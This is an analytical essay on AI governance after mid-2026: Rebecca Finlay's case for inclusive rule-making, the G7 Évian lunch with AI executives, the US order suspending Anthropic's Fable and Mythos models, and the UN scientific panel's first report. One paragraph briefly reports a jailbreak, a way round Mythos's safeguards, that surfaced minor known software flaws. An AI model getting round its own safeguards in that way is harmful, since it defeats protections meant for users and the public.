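# The Partnership on AI's case for inclusive AI governance after the UN panel's first report

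## What Finlay argued, and the terms needed to follow it

Rebecca Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* is a short essay about who should set the rules for artificial intelligence (AI), published on 1 July 2026 in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and public policy. Finlay is chief executive of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, civil society groups, universities and media organisations. AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Finlay argues for inclusive governance, in which those affected by AI in every region and sector take part in making the rules, not only the states and companies that build it.

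Two events prompted the essay. In mid-June the leaders of the G7, a yearly forum of seven rich democracies, had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies at Évian-les-Bains in France. Finlay recalls the image of a table for heads of state and executives with "the rest of the world looking on", and calls it a conversation "between the powerful and the more powerful". Then, on the day she published, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) released its first report. The UN General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. Governments and others would discuss the report on 6 and 7 July at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Geneva Dialogue), and Finlay had three proposals for them.

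### The G7, the General Assembly and the Partnership on AI

The G7 is Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also attending. Its leaders have met since 1975, at first without Canada. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The presidency rotates, and the country holding it (France in 2026) hosts the summit and decides which other countries to invite.

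In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly makes recommendations to states and adopts most resolutions without a vote, after informal negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. It adopted Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), in this way, creating both the panel and the Dialogue. Finlay writes that a resolution "of all 193 UN member states" established the panel. That is fair if it means that the text passed by consensus, but the UN General Assembly's library record lists the resolution as adopted without a vote, so no votes in favour were counted.

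The resolution gives the two bodies separate jobs, both limited to non-military AI. The panel writes a yearly report that must be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, meaning it presents evidence useful for policy without recommending any. In the Dialogue, governments talk with "all relevant stakeholders". Diplomats call such a process multistakeholder because companies, civil society and researchers take part alongside governments.

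The Partnership on AI (PAI) dates from 2016 and has more than 150 partners, according to its own announcement (Partnership on AI, 2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF among them, and both philanthropies and companies fund the work. PAI describes itself on its *About Us* page as "not a trade group or advocacy organization", but it had a settled view of the UN before July 2026. Its *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* (2025) praised the UN as a forum where every nation, "regardless of size or influence, has a voice".

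### The argument in five steps

Finlay writes in the compressed style of an opinion piece and does not state some of the links between her points. Her argument, in order, is as follows.

1. AI affects everyone's life, so it matters to everyone who sets the terms for it.
2. There are two ways to set those terms. The powerful can do it behind closed doors, or the world can build an independent, international scientific foundation for policymakers and citizens everywhere to use.
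3. Shared foundations have made durable action possible before. In 1944 governments set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which replaced a patchwork of national rules with one framework and contributed to a long fall in accident rates. Nations have shared the physics laboratory CERN for seven decades.
4. Policymakers now have to make consequential decisions about AI without verified measurements, technical standards or evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves.
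5. Governments should therefore build scientific consensus on AI through the UN. It is "not a perfect institution", but no other body has its international reach.

The essay's opening premise is easy to accept, though the effects are uneven. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, with adoption in the global South far behind the North. It also finds that many of the harms fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged, so someone who seldom uses AI can still have a great deal at stake. The essay leaves out the principle that would entitle people with a stake to a say. Political theorists call it the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Many decisions violate this principle without much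 protest. When a large central bank raises interest rates, borrowers in other countries pay more, but few people think those borrowers should vote on the rate.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks because its two options are not opposites. Closed doors limit who can attend and watch, while a scientific foundation concerns what the participants rely on. Governments can use published science at a private lunch or ignore it in a public meeting of 193 states. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirms that the Évian lunch was closed to the press, so Finlay's phrase about closed doors is accurate. But broadcasting the lunch live would not have given a seat to any country that France had not invited.

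The precedents in step 3 also support different conclusions. Finlay says that ICAO gave governments a common set of rules and that CERN gave researchers common scientific infrastructure. Someone could want common scientific infrastructure for AI but reject common rules.

The claim in step 4 about missing measurements has the best support. In its report, the panel calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions that could assess AI independently "embryonic". UN News (2026), summarizing the findings, notes that the companies developing the technology conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. Finlay compares the situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a shared definition of a car. The comparison mixes measurements with rules. Crash tests provide measurements, but somebody with authority still has to choose a speed limit and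 enforce it.

Step 5 has a timing problem. The same UN report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. Scientific consensus builds slowly, and the panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to the press release that launched the preliminary report (United Nations, 2026). Finlay does not address this problem directly, but her description of science suggests a reply. She wants findings that scientists publish, debate and revise, and says the process does not have to be perfect. On that view, a panel should report early and correct itself in public. This helps with facts that change quickly, but it helps less when a government has to commit itself, because a law is harder to revise than a report.

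### The three proposals

Finlay says one measure of success for Geneva is whether it leaves behind "a shared commitment to rigorous, inclusive scientific consensus-building". She says this means three things.

The first is "building coherence across efforts that have been largely moving in isolation". She names three such efforts: a UK-funded report on the state of AI safety; the Singapore Consensus, which sets research priorities for AI safety; and a counterpart report from the Global South that had yet to appear. In her scheme, the panel builds the evidence base and the Dialogue translates it into "direction for policymakers". A clear roadmap from the Dialogue would then connect the separate efforts.

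Finlay next argues for "strengthening the institutions already doing the evaluation work". These are the testing institutes, government-backed bodies that evaluate advanced AI models and are often called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finlay wants to link their work with the UN panel so that a wider range of countries helps define what the institutes measure and how.

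The third is "committing to building the infrastructure to advance open science", meaning research that others can inspect, check and build on. She cites the human genome, climate models and protein structures as achievements of openness, and argues that transparency makes progress verifiable without slowing it. This is the vaguest of the three, because she does not specify whether the infrastructure would be computing power, data archives or access to companies' models, or who would pay for it.

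All three proposals are about producing, connecting or publishing knowledge. None would give any country a vote or a veto it lacks today. The part about what the institutes measure comes closest, since whoever picks the tests has some influence over which risks get attention.

### Shared evidence and shared decisions

This matters because the essay opens with a larger complaint. Its title says that governance "can't belong to a few", and its early paragraphs are about "who gets to set the terms". There Finlay is making a claim about power, that everyone should share in the decisions. The proposals support a different claim, that everyone should share the evidence. Finlay moves between these claims without marking the change, though the first can be true where the second is not.

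In an invented example, a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A scientific panel then publishes tests in which the model gives dangerous medical advice far more often in one West African language than in English. A health minister in the region, the company's directors and the regulator in the company's home country all read the results on the same morning. The directors decide whether to repair the model or withdraw it, and the regulator decides whether to force them. The minister can write to them but has no say in either decision.

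The evidence is still worth having, because without the tests the minister would have had no reason to warn clinics or refuse to buy the product. But both are ways of coping with a decision that other people made.

Finlay could reply that evidence has to come first. She calls investment in scientific consensus "an important first step", and the panel gives her some support by finding that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. A vote would be worth little to a government that did not understand what it was voting on. But the same finding also shows that a published report falls short, because those countries would still depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and on other people's tests of those systems.

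The only step the essay names after the first is the "direction" that the Dialogue is supposed to supply. That term overstates what the mandate allows. Under the resolution, each Dialogue ends in a summary drafted by its two co-chairs, and according to a UN explainer published before the meeting, it would adopt no binding resolutions or regulations. Something closer to joint decision-making may follow in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. Those would only feed into a later review of the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding UN agreement behind the process.

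Finlay seems to hold both claims. In Geneva she told delegates that a safety standard "set by a few is not accountable, and it is not safe", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. In her essay she makes a reasonable case for sharing evidence, but on sharing decisions she only criticizes the present arrangement and proposes no mechanism to replace it.

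### Finlay's part in the meeting

Finlay discloses in the essay that she was due to co-lead a session at the event she recommended. The session was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, one of four themes on the programme according to a United Nations media advisory (2026). Jefford (2026), writing for the news site Geneva Solutions, later confirmed that Finlay co-chaired it.

The essay does not mention that PAI was preparing its own measurement projects. On 6 July, the Dialogue's first day, PAI announced a public tracker of what organisations do to make AI responsible and a yearly report assessing the results. PAI therefore benefits if governments come to believe that measurement is what is missing. The UN panel also concluded that measurement is missing, so PAI's interest is no reason to doubt that claim, but it gives reason to look harder at Finlay's choice of the UN to supply it.

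### Four questions for the cases

Finlay's argument relies on examples, including the lunch, the panel, aviation and CERN, and her own organisation is trying to put inclusion into practice. In each case, four questions help separate evidence from decisions: who takes part, who chose them, what they can decide, and what resulted.

The essay focuses most on who takes part. That alone can mislead, because a single host may have chosen everyone in a varied group, so it also matters who chose the participants. A G7 presidency invites whichever guests it wants. For the UN panel, the Secretary-General drew up a shortlist after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed the members.

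Some bodies can set binding rules, some can only make recommendations, and some can do neither. The UN panel is not allowed to make even recommendations. A very inclusive body can therefore have little decision-making power to share among its participants.

Whether the Geneva meeting succeeded depends on the standard applied. Finlay wanted it to produce a shared commitment to building scientific consensus. *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026), published by the same outlet a day earlier, set a lower standard. Komaitis expected no consensus on AI governance and asked only whether governments remained willing to engage with one another while competing over the technology. A meeting could meet Komaitis's standard but not Finlay's, and meeting both would not necessarily change what any company or government does.

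## The G7 lunch with AI executives at Évian

The lunch took place on 17 June 2026, the last day of a summit dominated until then by the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Its official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). President Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The host, President Emmanuel Macron, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. According to Axios, Altman, Amodei and Alexandr Wang of Meta also each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister normally sits.

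France had invited 12 technology executives, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Five were from large American companies. Six were from smaller firms, one for each of the other G7 countries: Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Synthesia of the United Kingdom, Domyn of Italy and Sakana AI of Japan. The other invitation went to Sarvam AI of India. Advance reports differ on who would represent Sarvam. The National named Vivek Raghavan, while a list on Euronext named Pratyush Kumar.

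Governments outside the G7 also took part. The G7 Research Group (2026), a University of Toronto project that tracks the summits, listed the participants France expected, including the leaders of five partner countries (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea), the leaders of Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, and the heads of the African Development Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. The photograph with Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) shows South Korea's president at the table beside Hassabis.

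### The order of 12 June

Five days earlier, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in Washington, Anthropic had received a letter from the US government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The letter told the company to suspend all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Firms that sell over the internet do not usually know their customers' citizenship, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in the world, saying it had to do so to comply.

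Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the fullest account of the reasons, though it gives only the company's side. The letter cited national security without details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, known software flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

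Other leaders cared more about how the order had worked than about who was right about the jailbreak. A single government department had cut off customers in every other country at the lunch without notice. Euronews (2026) wrote that Western allies now realised they could lose the most advanced US technology "at a moment's notice". Anthropic built Mythos to find flaws in computer code, so it can help a bank repair its systems or an attacker break into them. A country without access has to defend itself with weaker tools.

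On his way to the summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", Chan reported. Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. He also warned that American firms could lose value if they switched access on and off. He said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

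### What the executives proposed

Some of the proposals are better documented than others. Axios quotes Hassabis as saying that the world needs "a U.S.-led standards body" that works closely with other democracies, and Amodei as urging leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC said both men called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Only one of them supplied Amodei's detailed list, which included "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. One of the two and a third anonymous source said Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Carney's office did not immediately respond to CNBC.

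Altman's proposal is better documented because OpenAI released his words. He asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give nations a place to cooperate. The General Assembly had already given the job of analysis to the UN panel. Altman also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

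Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, afterwards described to reporters a forum for "the different democratic countries", led by the United States (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). He said standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, which suggests that countries would keep their access by adopting the standards. The plan also leaves some doubt about the word "globally", since China and many other states would have no part in writing the standards. Altman made a similar case in the Financial Times on 2 July. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a reply from the National University of Singapore, judged a US-led forum better than every country improvising alone, but pointed out that Altman had not mentioned the UN.

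The executives did not all want the same thing. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which sells AI that governments and firms can own and run themselves, told the gathering that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. He told the Associated Press that participants had discussed a "number of proposals" and that the consensus was "we need something".

### What the leaders agreed

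The G7 leaders agreed on very little about frontier AI. They explored common principles for access to advanced models but reached no joint declaration on access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). The Next Web found no binding commitment in any account of the lunch. Macron said that several democratic powers would start building a platform for common AI standards in the coming months.

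The summit adopted nine declarations, two of which deal with AI at any length. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". In a passage mostly about energy and commodities, they also call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions".

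The other text is the G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors. The leaders ask companies to build age checks and protective default settings into chatbots, and they support "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes that phrase as if the leaders had agreed to common standards for AI in general, but the full sentence limits them to measuring the "impact on minors' safety".

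In 2023 the G7 set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and later a framework for companies to report on how they follow it. The group therefore already had an instrument for the problem its guests were discussing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that none of the leaders' texts referred to the process, although an update to the reporting framework had come out in May.

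### The "trusted partner" programme

The other governments cared most about a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let approved outsiders, either countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. Leaders raised it mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the margins of the opening dinner, according to unnamed sources in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A White House official said only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies".

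Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue with a plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries through its programme for cyber defenders. But Commerce kept the power to withdraw access when it saw fit. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos on 1 July.

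Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made. That report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private releases. By September a "trusted partner" programme existed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes it as a way for companies to get models before the public does, which falls short of the guarantee that allied governments had wanted.

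Britain had a seat at the lunch, but in September the White House still asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. The reason, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was "because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two days after the Telegraph's story, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

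A narrower coalition may be forming over China. In November, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that nine governments had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks. The agreement resembles part of Amodei's reported list but differs from Altman's testing forum.

### How well Finlay's picture fits

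The lunch was held behind closed doors, and the published guest lists name no civil society group, trade union or independent scientist. Macron had met the G7's "engagement groups", the official channels for outside interests, separately at the Élysée Palace in Paris a week earlier, as photographs in BTA's *France G7 Summit* (2026) show. Even if every leader on the list came to the lunch, 178 of the UN's 193 member states had no leader there, though the two European Union presidents could speak for 24 of them.

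Finlay's phrase "the rest of the world looking on" leaves out the guests, including India, which has more people than the seven members combined. But France chose who came, and press accounts of the discussion are almost entirely about the executives and the G7 leaders.

The lunch was also a rare event, not part of a standing arrangement, so it is a weak symbol of how the powerful govern AI. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts it as only the second time in half a century that G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal summit session. The first was with the heads of internet companies at Deauville in 2011, also under a French host.

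A more serious problem is that the lunch decided nothing. The most consequential act of AI governance that month was probably the letter of 12 June, which one government wrote by itself. Six of the seven G7 leaders then spent the summit asking for access to models they could neither build nor control. Finlay called the lunch a conversation "between the powerful and the more powerful", and she seems to have meant that the companies were the more powerful. The US Commerce Department fit that description better that day, since it had just switched off Anthropic's main products. Her choice between a closed meeting and an open scientific foundation leaves out a state that acts alone.

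### What the compliance scores measure

Defenders of the G7 can answer that its members mostly keep their promises, however modest. Kirton reports that members have complied with 74% of their commitments on AI and quantum technology, and the United States with 76%. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, average compliance was 91% and US compliance was 84%.

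These percentages are converted average scores, not shares of promises kept. The G7 Research Group's analysts select some commitments from each summit and look for action by each member in the following months. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages the scores and converts them to a scale on which −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%, so 74% corresponds to an average of +0.48. Members that fully kept half of their commitments and partly kept the other half would score 75%, and members that only started work on each one would score 50%.

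Governments can score well under this method by making easy promises. For example, the finance ministers can satisfy the Évian request "to further discuss" AI by holding a discussion. The method also cannot separate what a government did because of the G7 from what it had planned anyway, and it does not measure whether AI became safer. It does not cover harm that no commitment forbade, and the American score of 84% did not protect the other members on 12 June.

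The group also grades how closely each summit's texts match goals that its analysts wrote beforehand. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the digital economy a B−, or 72%. One of the goals was to strengthen international cooperation on assessing and evaluating AI risks. The analysts gave it a B, citing the request to the finance ministers and the line encouraging dialogue between cybersecurity agencies.

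### Governing through small groups

The general case for small groups is stronger than the Évian lunch suggests. Seven governments with similar interests can agree on a text in days, while worldwide agreement is slow and getting slower. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a global standards body, says in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* that consensus has become "much more difficult" to reach. A small group can also bring in people who know the technology. Kirton observes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, and the executives at the lunch ran the companies that build the models.

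The G7 also has leverage over AI companies, because most of the leading developers outside China are based in its member countries, which can pass laws that bind them. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance*, an essay on the 2025 summit, lists things these governments could do together at little cost, including joint research on evaluating what models can do and sharing intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. They could do these things without the agreement of all 193 UN member states.

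Tom Wheeler, writing for Brookings, offers the best precedent. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering. Its standards were voluntary on paper, but a country that ignored them risked a blacklist that would damage its standing in financial markets. (Wheeler also credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision after the 2008 crisis. Central bank governors had founded it in 1974.)

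The Évian lunch only partly supports this case. The members met quickly but did not reach a quick agreement. The expertise in the room came from companies with money at stake, and Wheeler calls their standards proposal "obviously self-serving", since a single set of rules would spare them from having to follow different rules in each market. The United States held nearly all the leverage. The other members could offer markets and political support, but they could not make Washington share a model or stop it from withdrawing one.

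The usual objection to small groups is that those left out have no reason to accept what the groups decide. Bitter applies this objection to the G7, whose arrangements exclude China and so have a doubtful claim to "universal legitimacy". Allies raise it too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should take part in setting controls on AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

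Countries that need international banks follow the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering standards whether or not they helped write them. Countries that need American models might follow AI standards for the same reason. That pressure works much less well on China, which builds its own frontier models, or on any state that can turn to Chinese suppliers.

How much outsiders' consent matters also depends on the rule. If the G7 countries made their companies test models for dangerous capabilities before release, users in Nairobi would be safer, and Kenya would have little reason to object that it had not voted. A rule about which countries may use a model is different, because it benefits some people who were not there and harms others. Most of the argument at Évian was about rules of this kind.

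Wheeler would accept the executives' offer if civil society and governments join the companies in writing the standards, and if the standards are enforceable. The first condition would address Finlay's complaint about who was missing from within the rich democracies. It would do nothing for countries the G7 had not invited, and the second condition would make the standards harder for those countries to ignore.

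## The UN scientific panel and its first report

The panel that Finlay contrasted with the Évian lunch took nearly two years to set up. In 2024 an advisory group to Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a scientific panel and a worldwide dialogue on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That September, governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly settled the details in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

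No government asked for a vote on the AI text, although any could have. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that at the same meeting the US delegate did ask for a recorded vote on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" on the AI text but had not given up its priorities.

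### The vote on the members

Finlay's phrase "all 193 UN member states" therefore fits the resolution but not the appointment of the panel's members. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states cast no vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

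The US delegate's main objection was to the UN having any role in AI governance, but she also complained about "the nontransparent way" in which it had chosen the panel. Parts of the process were open. The UN invited applications from anyone between 25 September and 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. It also published its criteria: expertise in AI or related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions, sexes and levels of development. Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates, and Guterres recommended 40 of them. The complaint has some merit, because the published criteria are not enough to tell why these 40 were chosen over other qualified applicants.

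Governments voted on the 40 names as a single list. Ukraine objected only to the Russian member but abstained on the whole list. The General Assembly gave the panel its formal authority, but Guterres and UN staff largely chose its members.

### Who the members are

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, and 19 are women. Nine are nationals of G7 countries, and the panel includes far more nationalities than the group at Évian.

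The panel is somewhat less geographically diverse than its members' nationalities suggest. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the members from Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis teach at American universities, the Egyptian member teaches in Zürich and the Nigerian member in Canada. They work within the research systems of rich countries, though they may know their home countries very well. Others work closer to the problems they study. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, and Vukosi Marivate, at the University of Pretoria, co-founded the African language-technology group Masakhane.

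Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce each employ a member of the panel, and all but Microsoft also had an executive at the G7 lunch. Other members include Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory, and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, who chairs the country's national AI ethics commission. Yutaka Matsuo, also a member, chairs a committee of experts on AI strategy for the Japanese government. These ties make Finlay's contrast between a room of powerful people and an independent scientific body less sharp, although academics on the panel outnumber company employees several times over.

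### Three months of work

The members first met on 3 March 2026. The resolution calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads a separate international report on AI safety, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Over the next three months, the panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report "in about a month and a half", according to an automatic UN transcript.

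The panel's members brought together existing studies rather than doing their own research, and the report cites 386 sources on subjects from crop forecasting to child safety. For comparison, the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), takes six to seven years over each assessment, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three. These figures come from Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, points out that the older panels use the time to have drafts thoroughly reviewed.

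According to its disclaimer, the AI report represents "a broad consensus" of the members, none of whom "is expected to endorse every single point". Their agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", which is presumably a slip for "unanimous". A reader therefore cannot tell whether all 40 members agreed on a particular finding or only most of them. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the contents "the minimum we all agree on". The two descriptions cannot both be exactly right, because the disclaimer allows members to reject individual findings.

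The panel's members say their mandate includes documenting disagreements. They list questions that research cannot yet settle, such as whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies, but give much less space to their own disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report plays down these differences. They want the panel to publish how it decides when members disagree, set out minority positions and give a confidence level for each finding.

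On the day of the appointments, Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion, and to make them public. The resolution had left these procedures open. Oweke explains that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed operating rules.

### Independence from governments

Governments help choose the questions the IPCC answers, and they approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel's members, by contrast, had full discretion over their report's content, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the Assembly has no part in drafting the report.

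Oweke describes the choice as a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Nobody trusts the science if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore it if they have no involvement. Developing countries wanted light government guidance for the panel and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence and largely prevailed, so people from developing countries have many of the seats, but their governments have less say over the panel than they had asked for. This is an awkward trade for anyone who wants inclusive governance, because keeping the panel independent also limits the say of governments that have the least influence elsewhere.

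At the launch, an AFP reporter questioned the ban on recommendations. She said that the IPCC had also concentrated on describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun to tell governments what to do. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different things and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", which he thought had happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Scientists remain free to campaign for policies outside the panel, and both co-chairs do. His answer is a good defence of the panel's credibility, but it does not address the reporter's worry that governments can read a credible report and do nothing.

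### The figures on concentration

The findings most relevant to Finlay's argument concern who makes AI and who takes part in governing it. The panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. It credits these numbers to Stanford University's AI Index, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 for the United States and 30 for China, followed by South Korea with 5. Both counts put the American lead over China at about five to three, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, though it suggests that the panel would have benefited from more time to check its figures.

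Private companies produced 91% of the notable models. The panel concludes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". This gives more direct support to Finlay's complaint that a few people set the terms than the G7 lunch does, because companies make these decisions every day, whether or not their chief executives meet political leaders.

Computing power is even more concentrated. In March 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was everywhere else. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, and were more than a year old when the panel published them. The dataset is also incomplete. China's share in it rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 before falling back, and the researchers could not tell whether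 the rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

They add that a cluster's location does not determine who uses or owns it, since companies rent out computing power over the internet and build data centres abroad. Location matters most to a government that wants to inspect a data centre or cut off its electricity. The American order of 12 June, by contrast, reached Anthropic's customers everywhere because the company is American, regardless of where its computers were.

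The supply chain for AI chips gives a few other places some leverage. The panel names three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market for their step in chip production: Nvidia for design, TSMC in East Asia for making the most advanced chips, and ASML in Europe for the machines that print them. Treating AI as a matter for Washington and Beijing alone would leave out the governments that host TSMC and ASML.

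The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. The number comes from the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It predates the Geneva Dialogue, so it describes the situation that the UN process was meant to change. It also measures only presence, so it might fall if one of these countries sent an official to a summit, even if that country gained no influence.

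The panel argues that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as by their access to it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and countries that depend on foreign models may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards.

One of its examples resembles the first section's invented case of the health minister. Tigrinya is a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has translated its word for smallpox as "syphilis" and turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A developer that tests mainly in English would not discover errors like these. They are strong evidence for Finlay's proposal that more countries should help define what the testing institutes measure.

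The panel suggests that countries reduce their dependence by pooling money, data and computing power, perhaps with help from a global fund that Guterres has proposed. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* doubts that this would be enough. A country that paid its own companies to build data centres at home would have more AI but little more control over it if it still relied on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, and OpenAI's models.

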